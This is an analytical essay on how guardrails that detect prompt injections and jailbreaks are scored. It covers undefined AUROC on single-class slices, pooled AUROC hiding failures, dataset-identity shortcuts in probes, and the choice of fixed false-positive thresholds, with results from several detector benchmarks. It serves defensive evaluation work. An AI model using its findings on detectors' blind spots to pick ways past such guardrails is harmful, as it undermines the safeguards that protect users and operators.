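AP is undefined on a false-positive-only slice because recall is undefined. In this case, scikit-learn issues a warning and sets recall to 1 at every threshold. Precision is 0 at every threshold, so the reported AP is 0, even if the guardrail gave every harmless prompt the lowest possible score.

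### F1 and accuracy on harmless prompts

F1 is no better than AP on a false-positive-only slice. The slice has no true positives, so a guardrail that flags one harmless prompt in 10,000 gets an F1 of 0, as does one that flags all 10,000. A guardrail that flags none gets 0/0, which scikit-learn reports as 0 with a warning by default, so the best possible result looks the same as the worst. Users can set zero_division to return 1 instead, or nan ("not a number"), which marks the result as undefined.

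No fill value makes F1 informative on a slice with no positives. One can reasonably argue for 1, since a spam filter that lets every message through during an hour without spam has made no mistakes, and 0 would be an odd score for it. But a broken filter that never blocks anything would also get 1, and a single false alarm would drop a working filter to 0. The FPR is the better metric for this kind of slice because it distinguishes one false alarm from 10,000.

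Accuracy always has a value, but it equals recall on an all-positive slice and 1 − FPR on an all-negative one. Goehausen and Sousa avoid some of the confusion by calling 1 − FPR "over-defense accuracy". Gate's score of 97.3% on the 339 prompts in NotInject means that it wrongly flagged about nine of them.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, uses F1 as its main metric for a mixed test set. For 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, it uses FPR and states that recall is undefined. For a set of disguised attacks, it uses recall, and FPR is undefined. The paper also omits AUROC for the guardrails PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B because they didn't provide a continuous score in its tests.

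### What software returns for an undefined AUROC

Researchers usually calculate AUROC with a library, so the number in a results table may depend on which library and version they used.

Older versions of scikit-learn's AUROC function raised an error when the labels contained only one class. Since scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024), the function has returned nan with a warning. Its reference page, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, doesn't mention this case, so a user might discover it only from the warning. If an old evaluation script skipped single-class slices by catching the error, nan now passes into the rest of the calculation.

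Other scikit-learn functions handle a missing class differently, according to the library's source code. The function that draws a ROC curve fills the missing axis with nan. The one for detection error tradeoff curves, which plot missed detections against false alarms, stops with an error.

TorchMetrics, a collection of metrics for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, used a different convention in version 0.10. Its *AUROC* function returns 0 with a warning when a class is missing, although the documentation describes the score as "meaningless" in that case. The current *AUROC* documentation gives no such rule for two-class problems, but it includes an example with five classes, one of which is missing from the data. The missing class gets a score of 0 and counts in the average, lowering it from 0.667 to 0.533.

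TorchEval, another metrics library for PyTorch, multiplies the number of positives by the number of negatives, as in the pair formula, and returns an AUROC of 0.5 without a warning if the product is 0 (PyTorch, *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.auroc*). Burn, a machine-learning library for Rust, has a test in which all four examples are positive and the model classifies them correctly. The test requires an AUROC of 0.

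Filling in 0.5 or 0 is misleading because both values already mean something. An AUROC of 0.5 normally means the scores separate the classes no better than chance, and 0 means every harmless prompt outscored every harmful one. A single-class slice provides no evidence for either conclusion. An error or nan is less convenient, but it forces someone to decide how to handle the slice.

The chemistry library scikit-fingerprints lets the user choose whether its *auroc_score* function raises an error, returns nan or returns a specified number, such as 0.5 or 1, when one class is missing. The default is nan, which makes cross-validation ignore the affected part of the data. According to the documentation, single-class parts can easily arise when one class is rare. The problem can therefore occur even in a dataset that contains both classes.

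### How a fill value changes an average

Suppose a guardrail has AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 on two mixed slices, and a tester also includes three single-class slices. The average depends on what the software does with those three:

| Treatment of the three undefined slices | Example of software | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with 1 | Option in scikit-fingerprints | 0.97 |
| Skip | Default in scikit-fingerprints for cross-validation | 0.925 |
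| Fill with 0.5 | PyTorch's TorchEval | 0.67 |
| Fill with 0 | TorchMetrics 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Keep as nan | scikit-learn 1.6, with an ordinary mean | nan |

The guardrail and its scores are the same in every row. Only skipping gives the average of the AUROCs that exist, but that average, 0.925, covers two slices, and a reader might assume it covers five.

If two papers treat undefined slices differently, a worse guardrail can appear to be better. A guardrail with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 on two mixed slices averages 0.825 if its tester skips the three undefined slices. A guardrail that scores 0.10 higher on each mixed slice averages only 0.67 if its tester fills the undefined slices with 0.5. Using the same fill value for both keeps the order correct but shrinks the better guardrail's lead from 0.10 to 0.04, because both guardrails get the same value on three of the five slices.

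A reader who knows the fill value can remove its effect from the average. If the average over k slices is m, and u of them were filled with the value c, the average over the rest is (k × m − u × c) / (k − u). In this example, (5 × 0.67 − 3 × 0.5) / 2 gives 0.925 again.

### Slices with only a few examples of one class

AUROC has a value once a slice contains at least one example of each class, but the value may be very unstable. Consider a slice with 500 attacks and two harmless prompts. Although it has 1,000 pairs, its AUROC is the average of just two numbers, the share of attacks that outscore each harmless prompt. If those shares are 98% and 96%, the AUROC is 0.97. If the second harmless prompt were replaced with one that only 10% of the attacks outscore, the AUROC would be 0.54.

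Changing one example in a class of size m can change the AUROC by as much as 1/m, however large the other class is. WildJailbreak has about 210 harmless prompts in Fomin's benchmark, so changing one can shift its AUROC by at most about half a percentage point. The BIPIA slice in Goehausen and Sousa's evaluation has only 125 prompts. If it has the same proportion of attacks as Fomin's version, about six are harmless, and changing one could shift the AUROC by up to 17 percentage points.

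A confidence interval should show this instability, but the bootstrap, the usual way of calculating one, can fail. It draws random samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the metric on each. With 500 attacks and two harmless prompts, about 13% of the samples would contain no harmless prompts and would have no AUROC. Goehausen and Sousa avoid this by sampling each class separately within each dataset, so neither class can disappear.

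Their method can't make up for a shortage of examples, though. If a slice has only two harmless prompts, the harmless prompts in every sample are copies of those two, so the interval can't reflect how a third might have scored. Goehausen and Sousa also mark any dataset with fewer than 200 prompts as small. For AUROC, the size of the rarer class would be a better criterion, since a slice with 997 attacks and three harmless prompts wouldn't be marked under their rule.

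## Can AUROC be trusted once single-class slices are pooled?

AUROC can only be calculated on data that contains both attacks and harmless prompts, so a list of attacks or an archive of harmless emails has no AUROC of its own. A tester who wants one AUROC for a whole benchmark can pool the slices by putting all their prompts into one list and calculating AUROC on that. The result is correct for the combined list, but it can be a poor measure of whether a guardrail recognizes attacks. AUROC is based on pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, and in most of these pairs the two prompts may come from different sources. Such prompts usually differ in format, length and topic as well as in harm.

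### What a pooled AUROC averages

Suppose slice i contains Pᵢ attacks, slice j contains Nⱼ harmless prompts, and the pooled data contain P attacks and N harmless prompts in total. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of pairs in which an attack from slice i scores above a harmless prompt from slice j, with ties counted as half. Then:

Pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ / P) × (Nⱼ / N) × Aᵢⱼ

The proof only requires counting pairs. Every pair in the pooled data belongs to exactly one combination of i and j, and that combination contains Pᵢ × Nⱼ of the P × N pairs. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general result and apply it to credit scoring. Two earlier fairness papers, *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022),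 use the version for two groups of people.

The terms with i = j compare prompts within one slice, and the others compare prompts across sources. A recall-only slice has no harmless prompts, so its within-slice term has zero weight and the undefined Aᵢᵢ is left out of the sum. This is why pooling makes the software's warning disappear. The slice still affects the result, but only through cross-source comparisons.

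Those comparisons can hide a complete failure. Suppose a benchmark has 90 attacks from a published list, 90 harmless prompts from an email archive, and a mixed slice with 10 of each. A guardrail gives every prompt on the attack list a high score, every email a low score, and every prompt in the mixed slice the same middle score.

| Attacks from | Harmless prompts from | Pairs | AUROC for these pairs |
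|---|---|---|---|
| Attack list | Email archive | 8,100 | 1 |
| Attack list | Mixed slice | 900 | 1 |
| Mixed slice | Email archive | 900 | 1 |
| Mixed slice | Mixed slice | 100 | 0.5 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 0.995 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.995, although the guardrail can't distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt in the only slice that contains both. That slice contains just 1% of the pairs, so performing at chance on it lowers the pooled AUROC by only 0.005.

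This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data is absent from each part. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example in which points are scattered evenly within each of two regions of a square, but more densely in one. Using a point's horizontal position as the score gives an AUROC of 0.73 over the whole square, but 0.47 and 0.50 within the two regions.

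Pooling can also make a guardrail look worse. Suppose two mixed slices get these scores:

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring slice | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7 | 1 |
| Low-scoring slice | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2 | 1 |
| Pooled | | | 0.75 |

The ranking within each slice is perfect. But the attacks in the low-scoring slice score below the harmless prompts in the high-scoring one, so 4 of the 16 pooled pairs are in the wrong order.

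The pooled AUROC of 0.75 is misleadingly low if the slices represent two applications, each with its own threshold, because the guardrail then makes no mistakes. If one threshold must serve both applications, the figure reflects a real defect. A threshold of 0.4 catches all four attacks but flags half of the harmless prompts, while a threshold of 0.8 avoids the false alarms but misses half of the attacks.

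### How much of a real benchmark is cross-source?

The weights in the formula depend only on the slice sizes, so a reader can calculate them without any scores. The table below gives them for the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark. The counts are calculated here from the sizes and attack shares he lists.

| Attack from | Harmless prompt from | Pairs (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-only dataset | Harmless-only dataset | 946 | 34.5% |
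| Attack-only dataset | Mixed dataset | 347 | 12.7% |
| Mixed dataset | Harmless-only dataset | 1,062 | 38.7% |
| Mixed dataset | Different mixed dataset | 334 | 12.2% |
| Mixed dataset | Same mixed dataset | 56 | 2.0% |

Only about 2% of the pairs contain two prompts from the same dataset. The mixed datasets hold 39% of the prompts, but even their attacks are mostly paired with harmless prompts from other datasets.

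A classifier can get a high pooled AUROC by recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from. Suppose it scores each prompt only by the share of attacks in that dataset, so every AdvBench prompt gets 1, every BIPIA prompt gets 0.953 and every Enron email gets 0. These scores don't depend on what a prompt asks for, and within each dataset the classifier performs exactly at chance. Its pooled AUROC on Fomin's benchmark would still be about 0.974.

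An AUROC of 0.974 is therefore a more useful baseline than 0.5 for a classifier trained on some prompts from these datasets and tested on others. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B beats it, with an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which means that about 11 million of the 2.7 billion pairs are in the wrong order. Even if all of these were among the 56 million same-dataset pairs, the AUROC over those pairs would be about 0.80. The probe has clearly learned something beyond the identity of the datasets, but its AUROC on same-dataset pairs could be much lower than 0.996.

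A guardrail that never saw these datasets in training can't have memorized which ones contain attacks, so the 0.974 baseline applies to it less directly. Differences between the datasets could still raise its AUROC if, for example, it gives low scores to anything that resembles an ordinary instruction.

### What happens when a whole dataset is held out

Fomin tested how far his probes depended on familiar datasets by comparing ordinary five-fold cross-validation with tests on held-out datasets, which he calls leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. For the second, he pooled the scores from all 17 held-out datasets. He made the comparison with probes on four LLMs:

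| LLM | Cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. The four probes score almost equally well in cross-validation, but their held-out results differ by up to nine points. All four held-out figures are below 0.974, the AUROC of the rule that uses only the dataset each example came from.

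The held-out figures may be slightly too high. Fomin chose which layer of each LLM to use by its held-out accuracy, so he used the same data for selection and testing. He also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless and shared between harmless-only datasets. He writes that holding out a dataset eliminates leakage from these duplicates, but when a held-out prompt also appears in another dataset, that copy stays in the training data.

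Another detector shows a similar drop without pooling AUROCs. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier was 100% accurate on a random tenth of its data and 75.5% accurate on a test in which most attacks were of three types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, because the dataset's makers built prompts from shared templates.

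### Do the probes recognize datasets instead of attacks?

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has little to do with the task. Single-class datasets make this easy. If every email from Enron is harmless, anything that identifies an Enron email also predicts the correct label.

The LLM's internal activations contain the information needed for this shortcut. Fomin trained a separate classifier on them to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Uniform guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

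Fomin then looked for signs that the attack probes used this information. He compared each sparse feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets with its weight when one dataset was left out. He counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset reduced its weight to less than half of its original value or changed its sign. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts in the Llama probe and 22 in the Gemma probe. The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

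Finding shortcuts doesn't show that they cause the gap, and Fomin declines to claim that they do. When he removed the 14 features, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The main text describes this as a change in pooled AUROC, but the appendix reports it as a change in the average AUROC within mixed datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. If the appendix is right, the experiment is a weak test of the role of source identity, because a feature that only identifies a dataset is nearly constant within it, and removing that feature could hardly affect the ranking there.

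When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted the dataset, overall held-out performance fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect of removing the predictive directions ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the information identifying datasets partly overlaps with the information identifying attacks, so a developer can't delete the first without losing some of the second. None of the seven corrections he tried, including training the probe against a classifier that predicts the dataset, closed the gap.

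Fomin found that the gap persists without single-class datasets, which is good evidence that they don't account for all of it. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when he held out the dataset, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. (Including BIPIA, which is nearly all attacks, the gap is 41.1 points.) In a dataset that is half attacks, knowing the source gives an accuracy of only 50%, so recognizing the dataset can't explain the high cross-validated accuracy. The probe could still have learned templates or phrases peculiar to the attacks in each dataset, as the DeBERTa-v3 classifier may have done.

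But the reply concerns accuracy at one threshold, and it supports the claim that cross-validation overestimates performance on new datasets. It doesn't make the pooled AUROC a better measure. Because 98% of the pairs cross datasets, both 0.996 and 0.912 mostly measure how the probe ranks one source against another.

### Scores from different models

The held-out AUROC of 0.912 has a further problem, because its scores come from 17 different probes. Each dataset's scores come from the probe trained without that dataset. In 98% of the pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, the two prompts come from different datasets, so different probes scored them.

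*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) describes a text classifier trained four times, each time leaving out a different quarter of the data for testing. The four AUROCs were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but merging the scores into one list gave an AUROC of 80%. Each classifier ranked its own test examples well, but a score of 0.3 from one didn't mean the same as 0.3 from another. The two mixed slices in the earlier example had the same problem, but here the difference in score levels comes from retraining. Users of a deployed guardrail would never face that difference, because the guardrail is one model.

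Forman and Scholz recommend calculating AUROC separately for each test part and averaging the results. They found that the popular software package WEKA merged the scores in one interface and averaged the AUROCs in another. Averaging works when every part contains both classes. In Fomin's evaluation, 11 of the 17 test parts are single-class datasets, so they have no AUROC to average. This is one reason to pool the scores.

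Fomin's results suggest that his probes' scores are not well aligned across datasets. The threshold that gives the best F1 on a held-out dataset ranges from 0.01 for BIPIA and a small Deepset dataset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav, a balanced set of attacks and harmless prompts. With sparse features, a probe's average AUROC within the mixed datasets was 0.867, but its pooled AUROC was 0.838, though the two figures come from slightly different probe settings. Some of the 8.4-point drop for Llama could therefore be due to misaligned scores rather than a loss of ability to recognize attacks.

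Accuracy on Jayavibhav test prompts was 94.5% when the training data included that dataset and 69.1% when Fomin held it out. The choice of threshold can't explain the whole drop, because using the best threshold instead of 0.5 would have improved F1 by less than one point. The scores themselves no longer separated the classes well.

The problem is probably smaller in ordinary cross-validation, where each model trains on a similar mixture. Goehausen and Sousa found that the best threshold for their detector ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 over five training runs. They describe this as tight clustering, but it is a wide range for a score between 0 and 1. However, F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% in every run, so most scores are probably close to 0 or 1 and the exact threshold may matter little.

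### The same problem in medicine

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer in images from a US hospital and a UK screening program. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the US test images and 0.892 on the UK ones, but 0.945 on the two sets combined. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US exams and 31.4% of the UK exams, and the model gave higher scores to UK images whether or not they showed cancer.

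The decomposition shows how the combined figure could exceed both of the others. In the test, 590 of the 692 cancers were from the UK and 11,491 of the 12,781 exams without cancer were from the US, so about 77% of the pairs compared a UK cancer with a US exam without cancer. Tsue and colleagues report that the AUROC for these pairs was 0.367 higher than for the opposite combination, US cancers against UK exams without cancer. The formula then gives AUROCs of roughly 0.98 and 0.61, respectively, though these are calculated values, not published results. The 0.61 has a weight of only 1.5% in the pooled figure.

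Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries. AUROC rose to 0.861 on the US images and 0.918 on the UK images, but the pooled AUROC fell to 0.920. Choosing between the two models by pooled AUROC would have meant picking the one that was worse in both countries. Guardrail developers who select models on a pooled benchmark run the same risk.

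Separate sources can also inflate results in studies that involve no machine learning. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) discusses studies that recruit sick and healthy people through separate "gates", instead of testing everyone who arrives at a clinic with the relevant symptoms. The sick group may then contain mostly severe cases, which are easy to detect. The healthy group may lack people whose other conditions resemble the disease and who cause many of the false alarms in practice. A guardrail test that pairs AdvBench's blatant requests with Dolly's everyday questions has a similar design.

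Medical researchers have measured the inflation using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. Across 218 evaluations of medical tests, this ratio was about three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies with a separate control group as in studies of a clinical population. Suppose a guardrail has a true recall of 80% at an FPR of 10%, which gives an odds ratio of (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 36. Tripling that to 108 at the same FPR would raise the apparent recall to about 92%.

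A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the factor at 4.9 for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37, so this result adds little to the earlier one.

The medical effect may differ in size for guardrails. Unlike a blood test, a trained classifier can learn which dataset a sample came from, which gives guardrails an additional source of inflation. Separate sources can also make a test harder. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test set that combines attacks from one dataset with the harmless prompts of NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks. A detector that reacts to those words will do worse on this set than on a mix of attacks and ordinary text. Rutjes also considers separate groups useful when first investigating a new test. There is little point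 in testing a guardrail on harder data if it can't separate AdvBench from Dolly.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to report AUROC within each mixed slice. Differences between datasets, or between the models trained for each held-out dataset, then can't contribute to the score. For Fomin's Llama-based probe, the held-out AUROC within mixed datasets ranges from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, a set of attacks that manipulate context. The pooled figure of 0.912 does not show this range. However, within-slice AUROC leaves out 61% of his prompts, including every example from LLMail, InjecAgent and Mosscap.

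Even when a slice contains both attacks and harmless prompts, the comparison is still cross-source if the two came from different places, as in the set that uses NotInject. XSTest is a better example to follow because its safe and unsafe prompts are closely matched.

For single-class slices, some cross-source comparison is unavoidable, but testers can report it separately for each slice. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed suitable metrics for detectors of toxic comments. Such detectors had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity, so they gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned those groups. Borkan and colleagues compare the comments that mention a group with all the others, which they call the background, and calculate three AUROCs:

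- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments from the group. A low value means that the group's harmless comments are likely to cause false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments from the group. A low value means that the group's toxic comments are likely to go undetected.

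In a guardrail benchmark, each slice can take the place of a group. A recall-only slice then has a BNSP AUC and a false-positive-only slice has a BPSN AUC. The two invented benchmarks from the beginning of this section would give:

| Slice | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack list | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |
| Email archive | Undefined | 1 | Undefined |
| Mixed slice with tied scores | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
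| High-scoring slice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low-scoring slice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows separately the failures that a pooled AUROC combines. The 0.5 shows which slice has attacks the guardrail can't recognize, and the zeros show which two slices have scores on different levels. The size of the other slices also doesn't affect a small slice's result.

A low AUROC is easier to interpret than a high one. If the attacks in LLMail score below harmless prompts from elsewhere, no single threshold can catch them all without also flagging harmless prompts. If they score above, the guardrail may have detected the injections or only the format of LLMail's emails. Choosing a background that resembles the slice, such as harmless emails for LLMail, can reduce this ambiguity, although even emails from two collections differ in ways that a classifier can learn.

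Borkan and colleagues also propose the positive average equality gap, which needs only one class. It equals 0.5 minus the probability that a background attack scores above an attack from the slice. The gap is 0 when neither set of attacks tends to score higher, and −0.5 when every attack in the slice scores below every background attack. On a recall-only slice, it can reveal unusually low scores before anyone chooses a threshold, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

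In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report results separately for twelve families of jailbreaks, using harmless prompts from other sources. They found that a detector could have a high AUROC for a family and still catch few of its attacks at a low false positive rate, so they recommend AUROC only as a complementary measure. Source and class also coincided in the training data for one of their detectors, a probe trained on 800 harmless prompts from three datasets and 800 malicious prompts from three others.

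The published prompts for one family all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to the end, so a detector could catch them all by recognizing that request. To rule out this shortcut, Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 prompts with the same kind of string but different requests, and tested the requests without the string.

On a benchmark built from many datasets, shuffling the labels can show how much of a pooled AUROC depends on which dataset each prompt came from, but only if the labels are shuffled within each dataset. Goehausen and Sousa shuffled labels across their whole benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.51, which they interpret as evidence that their detector doesn't exploit the identity of individual rows. This shuffle also breaks the link between dataset and label, so it would give about 0.5 even for a detector that only recognized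 which dataset a prompt came from. Shuffling within each dataset preserves that dataset's share of attacks. On Fomin's benchmark, the rule that uses only the dataset would therefore keep its AUROC of 0.974. For any other classifier, the remaining AUROC would be what it could achieve without distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts in the same dataset.

A more direct way to fix misaligned scores from separately trained models is to keep one varied set of harmless prompts out of all training. Each time a recall-only dataset is held out, the same model scores both its attacks and the reserved harmless prompts, so each AUROC uses scores from only one model. The attacks and harmless prompts still come from different sources, but differences between retrained models no longer affect the ranking.

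## At what threshold should the slices be compared?

Recall from one slice and FPR from another describe how the same guardrail would perform in use only if the tester measured both at the same threshold. Raising the threshold tends to lower both rates, so a tester who uses a different threshold for each slice can report a combination that the guardrail can't achieve at any single threshold.

Suppose a guardrail gives these scores to 20 prompts in four single-class slices, and flags any prompt that scores at or above the threshold:

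| Slice | Class | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacks | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 |
| Email injections | Attacks | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 |
| Everyday questions | Harmless | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Office emails | Harmless | 0.65, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail catches every attack but also flags 30% of the harmless prompts. At 0.7, it flags no harmless prompts but misses half of the attacks. Someone who chose the best threshold for each slice could report a recall of 100% and an FPR of 0%, but no single threshold achieves both. Switching between the two thresholds in deployment would require knowing which prompts were attacks, which is what the guardrail is supposed to detect.

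The same mistake can happen with mixed datasets, where it is harder to notice. On BIPIA, Fomin's probe had its best F1 at a threshold of 0.01, and its F1 was 17 points lower at 0.5. Reporting the higher F1 beside the probe's 6.8% FPR on harmless datasets would be wrong, because that FPR was measured at 0.5 and would be higher at 0.01.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

The standard repair is to fix the FPR and compare recall:

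1. Choose a set of harmless prompts that the guardrail has not trained on, and a budget, such as an FPR of 1%.
2. Score the prompts and sort them from highest to lowest. With N prompts and a budget b, the guardrail may flag at most k = b × N of them, rounded down.
3. Set the threshold just above the score of prompt k + 1. If several prompts tie at that score, none of them is flagged.
4. Keep that threshold for every slice. Report recall wherever there are attacks and the FPR wherever there are harmless prompts.

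The harmless set needs to be large. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% FPR limit, the ten highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold, and the true FPR on similar text could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. One test set in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and recall "at 1% FPR" depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompt.

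When a tester compares two guardrails, each needs its own threshold, because their scores may be on different scales. What they should share is the FPR. Fomin compared his probe with PromptGuard 2, a small detector from Meta, first at the probe's default threshold and then at PromptGuard 2's FPR on the harmless datasets:

| Share of attacks caught | PromptGuard 2 (FPR 0.4%) | Probe, default threshold (FPR 6.8%) | Probe, matched threshold (FPR 0.4%) |
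|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

At its default threshold, the probe leads on three of the four kinds of attack but raises 17 times as many false alarms. At the same FPR, it leads on only one. Fomin writes in the introduction that probes beat PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched FPR, which the last column contradicts. The claim does hold against Llama Guard. At Llama Guard's FPR of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%.

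### The choice of harmless prompts

A budget of 1% means little without the name of the harmless set. In the invented example, suppose the budget is 20%, which allows one false alarm in five:

| Harmless set for the 20% budget | Threshold just above | Jailbreaks caught | Email injections caught | Questions flagged | Emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
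| Both sets together | 0.35 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Office emails | 0.50 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

A paper could report any of the three rows as "recall at 20% FPR". Recall on email injections ranges from 40% to 100% across them, even though the guardrail, the attacks and the budget are the same.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured this effect on real data. The harmless text in their benchmark for prompt-injection detectors is either ordinary conversation with a chatbot or what they call application-structured data, in which software joins an instruction, such as "summarize this passage", to the text it applies to. When they set their detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless application data, it flagged 1.61% of the conversations. A version trained without conversations flagged 2.15%. With the threshold set to flag 0.05% of the harmless application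 data, that second version flagged 0.32% of the conversations, more than six times the rate.

These differences are small compared with those in Fomin's benchmark, where a threshold of 0.5 gave an FPR of 0.4% on Dolly and 17.4% on Enron. Limiting FPR to 1% would allow a threshold below 0.5 on Dolly but require a much higher one on Enron.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, LLM Guard, which runs ProtectAI v2, caught no attacks at 1% FPR when the harmless prompts came from NotInject. On Qualifire, a more conventional benchmark, it had the highest recall at 1% FPR of the detectors tested. The attacks also differed between the two tests, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole change. But ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4% of NotInject in the InjecGuard tests, and a threshold high enough to reduce that rate to 1% would probably miss most attacks.

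### When AUROC picks a different winner

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages recall over every FPR from 0% to 100%, including rates that nobody would accept. The part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area.

Jacob and colleagues compared detectors on about 24,000 prompts. These are some of the results, including three versions of their own detector built on different language models:

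| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-large) | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard, the predecessor of PromptGuard 2, had the best AUROC of the five earlier detectors in the study, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at 1% FPR. PromptGuard's 0.109 lead in AUROC comes from higher FPRs, where it catches more attacks but blocks too many harmless prompts to be practical. The ranking of the two FLAN-T5 versions of PromptShield also reverses when they are compared by recall at 1% FPR instead of AUROC.

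The ranking by recall at a fixed FPR also changes with the FPR chosen. PromptGuard is ahead of InjecGuard again at 0.1% and behind again at 0.05%. Results at the lowest FPR budgets are also the least reliable. If half of the 24,000 prompts were harmless, a budget of 0.05% would allow only six false alarms. Some detectors in the study gave the maximum score to so many harmless prompts that no usable threshold could meet the strictest budgets, so their recall was recorded as 0%.

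PromptGuard's default threshold of 0.5 gave a recall of 22.8% and an FPR of 2.9%. To bring the FPR down to about 1%, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which cut recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at 1% FPR, but on its own test data, which contained different prompts.

The PromptShield detector has an advantage in this study because it was trained on the benchmark's training set, which contains attacks built from the same four templates as many of the test attacks, though with different wording and source text. The researchers also chose every detector's thresholds on the test data, and they write that they should have used the validation data. This gives all the detectors a small advantage, so it matters less for the ranking than for the recall a user should expect.

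More recent results also show that AUROC and recall at low FPR can rank detectors differently. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested detectors on 384 HarmBench attacks and 384 harmless instructions. One detector, which chose between two simpler classifiers, had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught no attacks at 1% FPR. A classifier based only on word frequencies had a lower AUROC, 0.67, but caught 11.1% of attacks. The two metrics agreed on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are similar language models. RoBERTa had both the higher AUROC (0.87 against 0.85) and the higher recall at 1% FPR (43.6% against 33.7%).

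For metrics such as F1, the paper chose one threshold for each detector on validation data and used it on all the test sets. For recall at 1% FPR, it used each test set's own ROC curve, so the threshold could differ between sets. These recalls show how well a detector could do on each set if the threshold that gives 1% FPR there were already known, rather than how a deployed system with a single threshold would perform.

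### One threshold for 16 datasets

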